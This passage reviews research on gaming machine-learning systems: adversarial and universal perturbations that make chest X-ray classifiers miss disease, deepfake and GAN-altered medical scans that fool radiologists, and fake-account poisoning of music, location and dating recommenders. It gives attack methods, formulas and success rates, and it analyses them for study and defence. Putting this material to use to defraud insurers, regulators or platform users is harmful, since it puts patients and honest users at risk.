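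According to the paper, American medical billing gives doctors a motive to cheat. Many earn a fee for each procedure, which rewards unnecessary ones. The researchers mention a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 needless operations. They expected insurers to respond by using software to confirm a diagnosis from the image before paying. A dishonest doctor could then alter images of harmless moles so that the software always confirmed the need for surgery. Chest X-rays offer a similar opportunity, since a positive finding often justifies a scan, biopsy or operation that pays much better than the X-ray.

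An insurer might want the opposite error. If the rules obliged it to fund eye surgery whenever software found diabetic eye disease, it could alter mildly positive images to pay for fewer operations. Regulators sometimes accept tumour shrinkage on scans as evidence that a cancer drug works. If software measured the tumours, the sponsor of a drug trial could alter the scans to improve the result. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that put the median revenue from a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval.

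They suggest that a careful cheat would choose borderline images. Specialists disagree about these, so a later reviewer would find it hard to prove that the software had been wrong. X-rays also suit an attacker because hospitals take them in standard positions and at standard exposures. An altered X-ray file reaches the software as the attacker left it, whereas an altered road sign has to fool a car's camera from many angles and in changing light.

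All these fraud scenarios were hypothetical. They depend on insurers and regulators giving software a deciding role, which the researchers predicted rather than observed.

### One pattern for many X-rays

Projected gradient descent requires a new calculation for every film. This is unnecessary with the simple classifier, because its weights are the same for every image and one set of 10,000 small changes lowers every score by 1. A neural network's local weights differ from image to image, so it is less obvious that a single pattern could work on many films. Such a pattern is called a *universal perturbation*.

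Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto tested this in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021), using seven network designs that they had trained to detect pneumonia. On average, the networks classified 98.4% of the test films correctly. For each network, the researchers calculated a single pattern that, when added to films, was meant to make the network label them "normal". The pattern's overall magnitude was 2% of a typical film's, and it was almost invisible.

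With the pattern added, the networks classified between 95% and 98% of the 540 test films as normal. Random patterns of the same size left the figure at about 50%, as expected when half the films really are normal. Even if every healthy film was still classified as normal, each network must have passed about 90% or more of the diseased films, which is the share that matters to someone hiding pneumonia. Patterns designed to produce the opposite result made the networks classify 92% to 95% of films as "pneumonia".

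Patterns designed only to cause errors had unpredictable effects. One made the network VGG16 classify most films as pneumonia, while another made the similar network VGG19 classify most as normal. A patient trying to hide an illness would be worse off using the first pattern than using none.

The COVID-19 study by Hirano and colleagues shows how an overall success rate can mislead. They attacked two public classifiers from the COVID-Net project, which sort films into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. Their stronger patterns made the classifiers label 94% to 98% of the test films normal, including almost all the COVID-19 films. With a pattern half as strong, the smaller classifier still labelled 65% of all films normal, but it labelled nearly all the COVID-19 films correctly. The increase in normal labels came from patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The test set had only 31 COVID-19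 films, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

An attacker may not need X-rays to build a pattern. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) calculated patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs converted to greyscale, then added the patterns to the pneumonia films. The widely used network Inception V3 then classified about 100% of the films as normal. Patterns designed to produce a "pneumonia" result were less reliable and succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

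According to the researchers, this happens because most medical networks begin as networks trained on everyday photographs and change little when developers retrain them on medical images, so they react to both kinds of picture in similar ways. When the researchers trained a network on medical images from scratch, the photograph-based patterns became less effective but did not stop working altogether. So a hospital can't protect its classifier just by keeping its X-rays private. However, the attacker still needs the network's internal numbers, which few people outside the company that makes a commercial product would have.

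### What attackers lose without access to the model

An attacker who lacks those numbers has two main options. One is to send altered films to the model and learn from its scores. The other is to build a stand-in model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real one.

Koga and Takemoto (2021) took the first approach in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*. Their procedure tries a small random change on a set of films, keeps it if the average score moves in the intended direction, and otherwise discards it. Repeating this many times builds up a universal pattern without any knowledge of the gradient. They used the same pneumonia films as the two previous studies and three of the same networks, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives the share of test films that each network classified as normal.

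| What the attacker has | Inception V3 | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random pattern) | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| The network's internals and X-rays | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| The network's internals and everyday photographs | about 100% | over 90% | over 90% |
| The network's scores and X-rays | about 65% | about 95% | about 50% |

With access only to scores, the attack worked as well as before on one network, much less well on another and not at all on the third, even though Koga and Takemoto allowed patterns twice as large as those in the second row. The procedure is also slow. It could require up to about two million scores, and a clinic that sent that many films to an insurer's software would attract attention. Still, a figure of 65% means at least 30% of the pneumonia films were classified as normal, and a cheat who faces no penalty for failing might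 accept those odds.

Aiming at any error gave a worse result for someone hiding a disease. All three networks then classified most films as pneumonia.

Attacks built on stand-in models have had very uneven results. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack cut accuracy on X-rays from 94.9% to 15.1%. But when Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto built patterns on Inception V3 and tried them on networks with other designs, the share of X-rays classified as normal fell to about 50%, the same as with random noise.

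Much of this difference comes from how similar the two models are. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier medical studies, including Finlayson and colleagues', had trained the stand-in and the target on the same data. They varied the training data in tests on retina photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue. Attacks became considerably weaker when the stand-in was trained on different data, and weaker still when its design also differed. If both models had first been trained on the same everyday photographs, attacks could carry over much better, even between different designs. Bortsova and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success, whether or not it was the result the attacker wanted.

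Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely only on standard networks and public data, and not to publish their design specifications. Secrecy has fewer drawbacks here than in the college example, where qualified applicants had to know the threshold to reach it. Honest patients don't adjust their X-rays to suit the software, so hiding its details doesn't directly harm them. But Hirano and colleagues object that closed models would slow medical research, because each hospital has too few images and needs to pool its work with others.

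All these attacks targeted research models, mostly trained on public collections. A commercial tuberculosis product trained on private films would probably be harder to attack from outside, but these experiments can't show how much harder.

### Attacks that use image generators

The gradient-sign methods treat an X-ray as a grid of numbers and can leave a fine grain across the picture. Recent attacks use image generators trained on X-rays to try to make changes that look like normal variation between films.

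Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, start from the radiologist's written report instead of the film. Their program reduces a report to a list of clinical signs, such as fluid or a mass, changes the list, and rewrites the report to match. A text-to-image generator then draws a new X-ray from the altered report. They applied this method to 3,590 films from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection, and tested seven networks on the resulting 14,360 images. On average, the networks failed on 80.1% of the images.

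That figure is weak evidence about gaming. The attack is meant to cause any error, and about 80% of the images include signs of a second disease, which changes their medical content. For these images, Rafferty and colleagues count a network as correct only if its two highest-scoring labels are the original one and the added one. If the program adds signs of pneumonia to a healthy film, a network that ranks pneumonia first and fluid second counts as fooled, because "healthy" is not among its top two labels. Films labelled healthy made up 45% of the originals.

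When the program altered only the signs of the disease already present, the failure rate was 47.3%. The alteration may not have caused all of those failures, since the networks were often wrong about real films too and may do badly on any generated image. A comparison with X-rays generated from unaltered reports would help to separate these causes.

The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the patient's own film. A generator compresses the film, adds some noise and then removes it, guided by a short text description that contains an invented word. The attacker adjusts the numbers that represent this word until the rebuilt film changes the classifier's answer. Because the generator has learned from real images, it tends to turn these adjustments into plausible texture rather than grain.

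The attack lowered the AUROC for detecting atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, from 0.79 to 0.39 for DenseNet, from 0.68 to 0.40 for EfficientNet and from 0.76 to 0.56 for ResNet. One clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of these films, which suggests that most of them still showed the same medical findings. The attack pushes classifiers towards reading diseased films as healthy and healthy films as diseased, so when there are only two labels, it could help someone cheat in either direction.

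In a second test, with 15 diseases, the attack counted as successful if the network missed every disease actually present, whatever else it reported. AUROC fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49 on the three networks. But success by this measure often wouldn't help someone who wants an all-clear. For one film that showed fluid around the lung, the older gradient-sign attacks made the network report no finding, while the new attack made it report emphysema. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 73.8% of films, a smaller share than in the first test.

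Pal and colleagues report that their method reduced performance more than older ones in almost every comparison, though this may partly reflect how they ran the older ones. Projected gradient descent lowered their ResNet's AUROC on atelectasis only from 0.76 to 0.75, but in Finlayson and colleagues' tests it lowered a ResNet's AUROC on another lung condition to zero. The new attack uses the classifier's gradient, so it needs white-box access, and the researchers leave its effect on unfamiliar models to future work.

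### Whether a cheat would simply swap the file

Apart from the patch, these attacks require someone to change the image file after the X-ray machine produces it and before the software reads it. A person who can do that can usually do something easier, such as replacing the file with a healthy stranger's X-ray or rewriting the report. This objection is hard to answer within a single hospital, where a corrupt employee who can edit a patient's record doesn't need to calculate changes to the image that would fool the classifier.

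The objection is weaker when one party supplies the film and another's software judges it. A clinic that bills an insurer can't edit the insurer's report, but it can easily alter the file before sending it. Bortsova and colleagues stress that people with a financial motive are often already inside the healthcare system and don't have to break into it. A screening programme that reads films from distant clinics would be in the same position as the insurer if a clinic's staff took bribes from applicants.

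Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on unprotected servers in 67 countries. Outsiders could use those images to help train a stand-in model, but they would still have to break into a system to replace an X-ray.

The clinic could instead send somebody else's film, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new film with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for the same body under another name. These checks would catch a borrowed film but not an adversarial example made from the patient's own film. The same applies to a drug trial in which a regulator verifies that every scan comes from the right patient. Bortsova and colleagues add that altered images could be harder to detect than false diagnostic codes, which dishonest providers already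 use.

This reply holds only if the recipient makes such checks and has something to compare. A first-time visa applicant may have no earlier film on record, so the checks could easily miss a healthy cousin who took his place at the appointment. Adversarial examples would be more useful to a clinic that submits hundreds of claims to the same insurer, because the clinic would otherwise need a constant supply of borrowed films and learns a little more about the software from each decision.

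## Tests of whether people notice the manipulation

The usual answer to gaming is to have a person check the evidence. *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2026) tested how well this works. The study involved 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them genuine and half computer-generated.

### Computer-generated X-rays

ChatGPT produced fake X-rays of various parts of the body, and RoentGen, an image generator from Stanford, produced fake chest X-rays. The radiologists did not know at first what the study was about. They rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set, and the researchers then asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual.

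Only 41% of the radiologists mentioned computer-generated images, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) gives the figure as seven of the 17. A radiologist who had noticed only a few of the fakes could still be one of the seven, so the radiologists may have caught well under 41% of the fakes at this stage. In ordinary work, nobody even asks radiologists whether an image looks unusual.

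The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to sort the real from the fake. On the ChatGPT set, they got 75% right on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%; guessing would give 50%. Hall quotes the lead researcher saying that one in five of the fakes went undetected. If the radiologists caught 80% of the fakes and were right 75% of the time overall, they must have called roughly 30% of the genuine X-rays fake.

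RSNA reports that accuracy on the chest X-rays ranged from 62% to 78%. In the study's abstract, those numbers are the 95% confidence interval around an average of 70%. That interval expresses uncertainty in the average, so some individuals may have scored outside it.

The radiologists had between zero and 40 years of experience, but this made no detectable difference to how well they did. Radiologists who specialise in bones, joints and muscles did better than the others, perhaps because unnaturally smooth bones were the most common clue. Other clues included very even grain and lungs that were too symmetrical.

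Software was no more dependable. The researchers gave the same task to four multimodal models (language models that also accept images). The models' accuracy on the chest X-rays ranged from 52% to 89%. GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT fakes, scored 85% on those images but about 76% on RoentGen's.

These results may already overstate how well radiologists do. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer general-purpose generators, one from the GPT family and one from the Gemini family. Each generator drew two X-rays for each of 320 patients with a heart or lung condition, one from the patient's written findings alone and one from those findings plus a healthy person's X-ray.

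Four radiologists looked at these 1,280 fakes and the patients' 320 genuine X-rays one at a time, without knowing how many were fake. They caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the genuine X-rays. They caught 56% of the fakes generated from text alone, but only 34% of those based on a real, healthy X-ray, and 30% of those the GPT model had based on one.

This second method would suit a healthy person making a false claim. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could turn their own normal X-ray into plausible evidence of disease. The fake might also pass a comparison with the claimant's earlier X-rays. The researchers did not test whether the fakes keep enough of the original anatomy to pass that comparison, or whether they show the disease correctly. A claim could still fail if a doctor finds the illness itself implausible.

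The radiologists did better when they saw each fake they had missed beside the genuine X-ray whose findings it was meant to show. They then picked out the fake 79% of the time for the GPT model and 84% for the Gemini model, compared with 50% for guessing. An insurer could not make this comparison, because a claimant who invents a disease has no genuine X-ray showing it.

### Cancers added to and removed from genuine scans

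A person can defeat some attacks without noticing them. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that the faint pixel changes in many adversarial examples do not change the visible signs of disease. A radiologist will probably still reach the right diagnosis and see that the software's answer does not match the image. This protection disappears if someone alters the anatomy shown, because the radiologist then relies on the same false evidence as the software.

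Two earlier experiments tested alterations of this kind made with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The results apply to the technology of 2019 and 2021.

*CT-GAN* (2019) trained generators to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. CT scans are three-dimensional, so a convincing change has to fit the surrounding tissue from every angle. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered.

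| Scans | Readings across the three radiologists | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 60 | 59 correct diagnoses |
| Cancer added | 90 | 89 diagnoses of cancer |
| Cancer removed | 90 | 81 in which the radiologist found no cancer |

Afterwards, only one of the three radiologists mentioned noticing something odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been. They agreed that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A prize-winning screening program found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. Having both the software and a radiologist read each scan would therefore have given little protection.

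The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, 10 of them altered. The radiologists were 61% accurate at telling added tumours from real ones, and 39% accurate at telling places where a tumour had been removed from places that had never had one. Most of their correct answers in the second task were for untouched places. Between them, they judged 30 removals and recognised two. A removed tumour leaves what looks like ordinary lung, so a suspicious reader has less to examine than when a tumour has been added.

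The researchers also tested a cruder method, using a program to paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans as fake.

Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of tampering with mammograms on both a diagnostic model and people. The model misclassified 251 (69%) of the 363 test images it had classified correctly before the alteration. Removing a cancer changed its answer on 42 of 44 images, and adding one changed it on 209 of 319. The model was not strong, since it had missed about 40% of the cancers in the original images.

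Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were genuine, without having to make a diagnosis. In one early session, three of the five called 40% to 45% of the images fake, not knowing that all of them were genuine. In the next session, half the images were fake, and individual radiologists caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They spotted images with a cancer removed about as often as images with one added, unlike the readers of the CT scans.

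The researchers also trained the radiologists by showing each one 100 genuine mammograms next to the altered versions, with a third image marking the differences. They then repeated the test with new images.

| Experience | Fakes caught before training | Fakes caught after | Genuine images recognised before | Genuine images recognised after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
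| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues trained five radiologists to spot fakes only by having them look at examples, without any explanation. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years mostly became more suspicious of every image, and the least experienced caught fewer fakes than before. On average, the share of fakes caught rose from 46% to 49%, while the share of genuine images recognised fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues still think better training could help.

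### Fake dating profiles

In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, Whitty (2019) tested whether 261 people in Britain who had used dating or social networking sites could recognise fraudulent dating profiles. After reading a definition of a romance scam, each person rated 20 profiles, ten genuine and ten fake, as real or a scam.

Whitty's participants each judged 20 profiles and got an average of 13.51 right, or 68%, against 50% for guessing. They did about equally well on both kinds of profile, correctly identifying 6.74 of the ten fakes and 6.77 of the ten genuine ones. *Tainted Love* (Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, 2023), a review of research on romance fraud, reports the average as 13.51 out of 40, which would be far worse than the 20 expected from guessing. The mistake probably arose because Whitty drew each participant's 20 profiles from a pool of 40.

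People who took longer to answer were more accurate, and this was the strongest predictor of accuracy that Whitty found. People who believed they had spotted a scam profile before also did better, judging about 0.7 more profiles correctly, while those with highly romantic beliefs about love did worse. Together, the predictors explained only 13% of the differences in accuracy between people. Whitty suggests that dating sites could advise users to take their time, but she did not test whether slowing people down makes them more accurate.

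The fakes may also have been easier to spot than average. They came from a public list of known scammers, so someone had already caught each one. The published example, a contractor called "Richkid01", has a description full of spelling mistakes. Fraudsters can now use chatbots to write fluent text, so a test with current profiles might well give a lower score.

### When fakes are rare

Fakes made up half of the images or profiles in several of these tests, and 80% in Wang and colleagues' test. Their *prevalence*, the share of all instances in a live system that someone has manipulated, is probably far lower in a hospital or an insurer's files. If so, a reader who suspects manipulation there is much less likely to be right than in the tests.

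In Wang and colleagues' test, 96% of the X-rays that the radiologists flagged were fake. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 are fake, and its reviewers perform as those radiologists did. They would catch 45 fakes, miss 55 and wrongly flag about 750 genuine X-rays, so only about one flag in 18 would be right.

False alarms do less harm in dating. Whitty's participants rejected about a third of the genuine profiles, but a cautious dater loses little by doing this when there are plenty of others. The honest people they reject miss a possible match and never learn why.

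In ordinary work, reviewers might also catch a smaller share of fakes than the tests suggest. People who expect fakes look for them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high proportion of fakes in their test may have affected how vigilant the radiologists were. The CT experiment and the first stage of the *Radiology* study were closer to ordinary work in this respect, because the readers weren't warned. But fakes were common in those tests too, which gave the readers many chances to notice something.

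Researchers report how often readers catch a generator's typical output, but a claimant who wants to cheat needs only one convincing X-ray and can discard the rest.

### What readers could check outside the test

In other ways, the tests make the task harder than it would be in practice. Zhou and colleagues note that radiologists normally have the patient's history, previous diagnoses and earlier images, which can quickly reveal that a whole image is synthetic or belongs to someone else. An earlier scan could also show that a tumour had vanished without treatment. The readers in the tests of synthetic X-rays and altered mammograms had none of this information.

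The readers also had no file record to consult, because Wang and colleagues exported every X-ray as an ordinary picture file, cropped it to a square and removed the patient's details. A hospital could check whether its own machine had taken an X-ray at the stated time, or whether the file carried a valid digital signature. An insurer that receives a picture from a distant clinic may be able to check very little, so its position is closer to that of the readers in the test.

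Daters can look beyond the profile too. Bilz and colleagues describe an analysis by Cross and Layt of 509 victims' reports, in which the most common response to suspicion was to search the internet for the person's photographs, name or messages. But a search helps only people who think to do one, and when Obada-Obieh and colleagues interviewed ten ordinary online daters, only three said they looked for a match's social media accounts as a precaution.

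People who notice something wrong may still not act on it. The CT radiologists had little confidence in their judgements even after the warning, and the researchers thought that many would not report a suspicion for fear of being wrong. In Whitty's earlier interviews, romance fraud victims recalled feeling uneasy early on, but they either ignored the feeling or confronted the scammer, who convinced them that he was genuine.

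## Simulated attacks on content and dating recommenders

A fake listener rarely has to fool a person, whereas a doctored X-ray may have to get past a radiologist. The recommender uses the fake listener's plays to suggest songs to other people, who see the song but not the accounts behind it. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of gaming in simulations. They take a public record of ratings, plays or visits, add invented users, train a recommender on the combined data and count how many real users would now see the promoted item.

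### How false users change a recommendation

A simple form of collaborative filtering predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of her nearest neighbours, the users whose past ratings most resemble hers. Suppose a music service uses five neighbours, and all five of Maria's gave a song 2 out of 5. The prediction is their average, 2.0, so the song stays off her screen. Someone then creates two accounts that copy the tastes of listeners like Maria and rate the song 5. If these accounts resemble her more closely than two of her real neighbours do, they take those neighbours' places, and the prediction becomes

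(2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 3.2.

Many systems give closer neighbours more weight, which further increases the fakes' influence. If each fake counts twice as much as a real neighbour, the prediction rises to 3.7.

The fakes reach Maria only because of the other songs in their histories, which researchers call filler items. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple ways to choose them. A random attack picks them at random, while a bandwagon attack includes some very popular items so that the fakes have something in common with many real users.

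Most newer recommenders predict interest without looking up neighbours. Matrix factorisation, a widely used method, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, then predicts interest by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If Maria's numbers are (0.9, 0.1) and the song's are (0.2, 0.8), the prediction is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Suppose many fake accounts with tastes like Maria's play the song. To fit their plays, training moves the song's numbers towards theirs, perhaps to (0.7, 0.5), and Maria's prediction rises to 0.68. Deep recommenders pass such lists through the layers of a neural network, which can capture more complicated patterns. They also learn from records of what users did, so false records can distort their predictions.

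### Calculating a fake history

As with X-ray classifiers, an attacker without access to the real model can train a substitute, in this case on whatever user data they can collect. They then search for the fake histories that would promote the target most once the substitute had learned from them. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

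choose *F* to minimise *L*ₚ(θ(*F*)), where θ(*F*) is the θ that minimises *L*ₜ(*R*, *F*; θ).

Here *R* is the real users' histories, *F* is the fake ones, and θ is the recommender's internal numbers. The inner problem is ordinary training: the recommender finds the θ that best fits all the histories, real and fake. The outer problem is the attacker's. The promotion loss *L*ₚ is small when the trained recommender ranks the target highly for real users. Tang and colleagues use

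*L*ₚ = −Σᵤ log( exp(*s*(*u*, *k*)) / Σᵢ exp(*s*(*u*, *i*)) ),

where *s*(*u*, *i*) is the predicted score of item *i* for user *u*, and *k* is the target. The fraction is the target's share of each user's predicted interest. If three songs score 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the last, its share is 9%. Raising its score to 2 increases the share to 42%.

Attacking a recommender with fake histories is harder than attacking an X-ray classifier, which stays the same while the attacker alters the film. Every change to a fake history changes the recommender itself, so the attacker has to retrain the substitute model to test each change exactly.

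Huang and colleagues also cap the number of fake users and the number of items each one rates, because an account that rates thousands of items looks suspicious. They make the fake users' ratings follow the same statistical pattern as real ratings of the same items, and vary the filler items so that the fake users don't all have the same favourites.

### Fake users that look real

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, describe their method as the first to use machine learning to design such attacks. They turned each real user's film ratings into a small picture, with one pixel per film, and trained a generative adversarial network to produce similar ones. They then adjusted 64 of the resulting fake users to serve the attacker's purpose. They used two datasets from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The fake users made up about 6% of all users in the smaller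 dataset and 1% in the larger.

The fakes' ratings stayed statistically close to real ones. The attack was good at removing a film from one person's list. The researchers tried to push the top recommendation of each of 55 users out of that user's top ten, and failed for only two. Lowering a film's average predicted score among everyone who had not rated it was much harder. The researchers aimed for a one-point drop for each of 29 films and achieved it for six. For another six, the average did not fall at all.

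The attack worked better when the fakes targeted only the user most likely to enjoy *The Joy Luck Club*. Predictions for the five most likely viewers fell by an average of 8 points, and those for the five least likely rose by about 6. Ratings ran only from 0 to 5, so changes this large suggest that the recommender was already unstable.

These tests resemble sabotaging a competitor. None tried to promote an item, although removing one film from a list of ten makes room for another. The recommender used matrix factorisation rather than deep learning, and the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

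### Whether the fakes work on another recommender

Tang and colleagues criticised earlier attacks for assuming this knowledge. Researchers had tested the fakes on the same model they used to calculate them, which shows how bad an attack could be but not what an outsider could achieve.

Tang and colleagues also argued that earlier researchers had made their own attacks too weak. A fake history affects real users' recommendations mainly by changing what the recommender learns, and the usual calculations left this effect out. They direct this criticism at several studies, including later work by Christakopoulou and Banerjee, but it applies less to the 2018 method, which briefly retrained the recommender after each trial change.

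Following the effect through all of training takes a lot of memory and time, so Tang and colleagues tested a shortcut on invented data representing 900 real users and 100 fake ones. The attack put the target in the top ten for 57% of real users with the full calculation, and for 37% when they followed only the last 5% of the training steps. The recommender's accuracy on its other suggestions hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy might not notice the attack.

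The researchers then used records from Gowalla, a social network whose users reported the places they visited. They removed users and places with little activity, which left about 13,100 users and 14,000 places. They used a matrix factorisation model to calculate 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the real ones, and trained other recommenders on the combined data. The table gives the share of real users whose list of 50 suggestions included at least one of five promoted places.

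| Recommender attacked | Popular venues, before | Popular venues, after | Obscure venues, before | Obscure venues, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuMF (neural network) | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE (neural network) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| ItemCF (nearest neighbours) | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

The popular venues were in the top 5% by number of visits and the obscure ones in the bottom half. The attack worked on all three recommenders, even though the researchers had used a different model to generate the fake accounts. On Mult-VAE, 131 fake accounts got a popular venue recommended to roughly 950 more people.

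Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote. In percentage points, obscure venues gained less than popular ones on five of the six recommenders they attacked, all except NeuMF. Relative to where they started, obscure venues gained far more than popular ones on all six.

The fake users visited a mix of popular and obscure venues similar to real users', so checking how popular their choices were would not have easily exposed them. But they stood out in Mult-VAE's internal map of users, so an operator who identified one fake could look for others near it.

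### How many real users see the item

Huang and colleagues designed their fake users specifically to attack NeuMF. They trained a substitute model to behave like a recommender that an attack had already compromised, then gave each fake user the items that the model predicted the user would like.

The table shows the *hit ratio*, the share of real users whose top ten included the target. In these results, there were 5% as many fakes as real users. Last.fm is a music site, and the two MovieLens datasets had 943 and 6,040 real users.

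| Data and target | No attack | Fakes with random histories | Calculated fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last.fm, randomly chosen artists | 0.24% | 2.16% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, unpopular artists | 0.03% | 1.18% | 1.61% |
| Smaller MovieLens, randomly chosen films | 0.25% | 0.78% | 1.51% |
| Smaller MovieLens, unpopular films | 0% | 0.25% | 2.06% |
| Larger MovieLens, randomly chosen films | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.99% |
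| Larger MovieLens, unpopular films | 0% | 0.24% | 0.60% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that unpopular artists reached about 50 times as many listeners, but the absolute numbers are much less impressive. The Last.fm data had 701 real users, so the attacker needed 35 fake accounts to reach about 11 people. In every row of the table, the fake accounts outnumbered the real users who saw the target.

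Still, a hit ratio of 1.61% is high for an unknown artist. Each list has ten places and there are 1,594 artists, so the average artist appears on 0.63% of lists. The attack raised artists whom the system almost never recommended to about two and a half times the average exposure.

Calculating the fake users' histories helped much less on Last.fm than on the smaller MovieLens dataset. Fake users with random histories achieved most of the gain on Last.fm, so someone promoting an artist might not need a substitute model.

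The attack still worked when the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the system. On the larger MovieLens dataset, an attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings achieved a hit ratio of 0.92% for randomly chosen films, compared with 0.99% when the attacker knew all the ratings. On the smaller dataset, changing the number of layers in the target network made little difference. That was a mild test, however, because the target was still the same kind of recommender and learned from the same data.

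### Getting by with fewer accounts

On a platform with a million users, an attacker would need 50,000 fake accounts to equal 5% of users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that even 1%, which they describe as the usual minimum in earlier research, would take 10,000. Their own attack uses 0.1% or 0.05%, which would be 1,000 or 500 accounts.

Suppose a manipulator wants a recommender to show rock fans an obscure folk song. Rock fans have little in common with the song's few listeners, so promoting it to them directly takes many fake accounts. The IndirectAD method first finds a *trigger item* that is easy to recommend to rock fans, such as a rock song. The fake accounts promote the rock song and also play the folk song. The recommender learns to associate the two songs, so promoting the rock song also helps promote the folk song.

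Mao and colleagues tested this on book and craft purchases from Amazon, on video games from the Steam store and on MovieLens. Their main example used the Amazon book data and a matrix factorisation recommender. Adding 0.1% fake users put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of the real users they evaluated, and adding 0.05% did so for 0.38%. The closest rival method achieved zero in both cases. These percentages are not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues', because the lists here were twice as long and the attacker aimed at a chosen group of users.

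Fake accounts that play both the trigger and the target also leave a trace, since an operator could search for pairs of items that suddenly share an audience. Mao and colleagues therefore tried a version in which only some of the fake accounts play both items. It still promoted the target, but less strongly.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that requires the attacker to know less. The attack proceeds in rounds, and after each one the attacker uses the platform's recommendations to the fake accounts to plan the next. This is a realistic source of information because any user can see their own recommendations. The drawback for the attacker is that the accounts have to avoid being removed between rounds. The method also tries to keep the fake accounts inconspicuous, but the attacker sets the standard for this, and a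 platform may look for something else.

Social networks can recommend people as well as posts. F-Secure's *New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated* describes simulated attacks in which false retweets made a recommender more likely to suggest one particular user to another. The security company reports that very few retweets were enough. Changing a single suggestion is much easier than reaching 1% of all users, as the 2018 film experiments also showed.

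### Why dating recommenders can favour scammers

Researchers call the two-sided prediction that dating apps make *reciprocal recommendation*. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) puts recruitment in the same category, because neither a date nor a job placement happens unless both sides agree. It adds that profiles in these systems supply data to the recommender but also persuade other people to make or accept contact, which gives users a good reason to fill them in and sometimes to make them inaccurate.

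A dating recommender can learn from messages much as a music service learns from plays. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes one such system and evaluates it on data from a major Chinese dating site. The system treats two users as having similar interests if they message the same people, and as similarly attractive if the same people message them. It then calculates a reciprocal score for each possible pair and recommends the people with the highest scores.

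Scammers could in principle game both kinds of similarity, though Xia and colleagues studied matches, not fraud. A scammer can imitate a genuine user's interests just by writing to the same women. To appear similarly attractive, he needs messages from the women who write to that user. Stolen photographs may attract these messages, or a fraud ring could send them from its own fake accounts.

The most direct evidence on scammers comes from Pizzato, Akehurst and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Suspicious Profiles on People Recommenders*. They collected suspicious dating profiles, rather than inventing fake users to attack a recommender, and examined how these profiles affected different kinds of reciprocal recommendation. A collaborative method learned from users' behaviour towards one another, while a content-based method called RECON used their characteristics. They also tested a hybrid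 of the two.

Pizzato and colleagues found that the suspicious profiles strongly influenced collaborative methods but not the purely content-based one. Bilz and colleagues, describing the experiment, link recommendations of highly suspicious profiles to a preference for popular, active users who interact a lot and usually reply. Palomares and colleagues likewise say the concern arises because scammers are likely to become popular.

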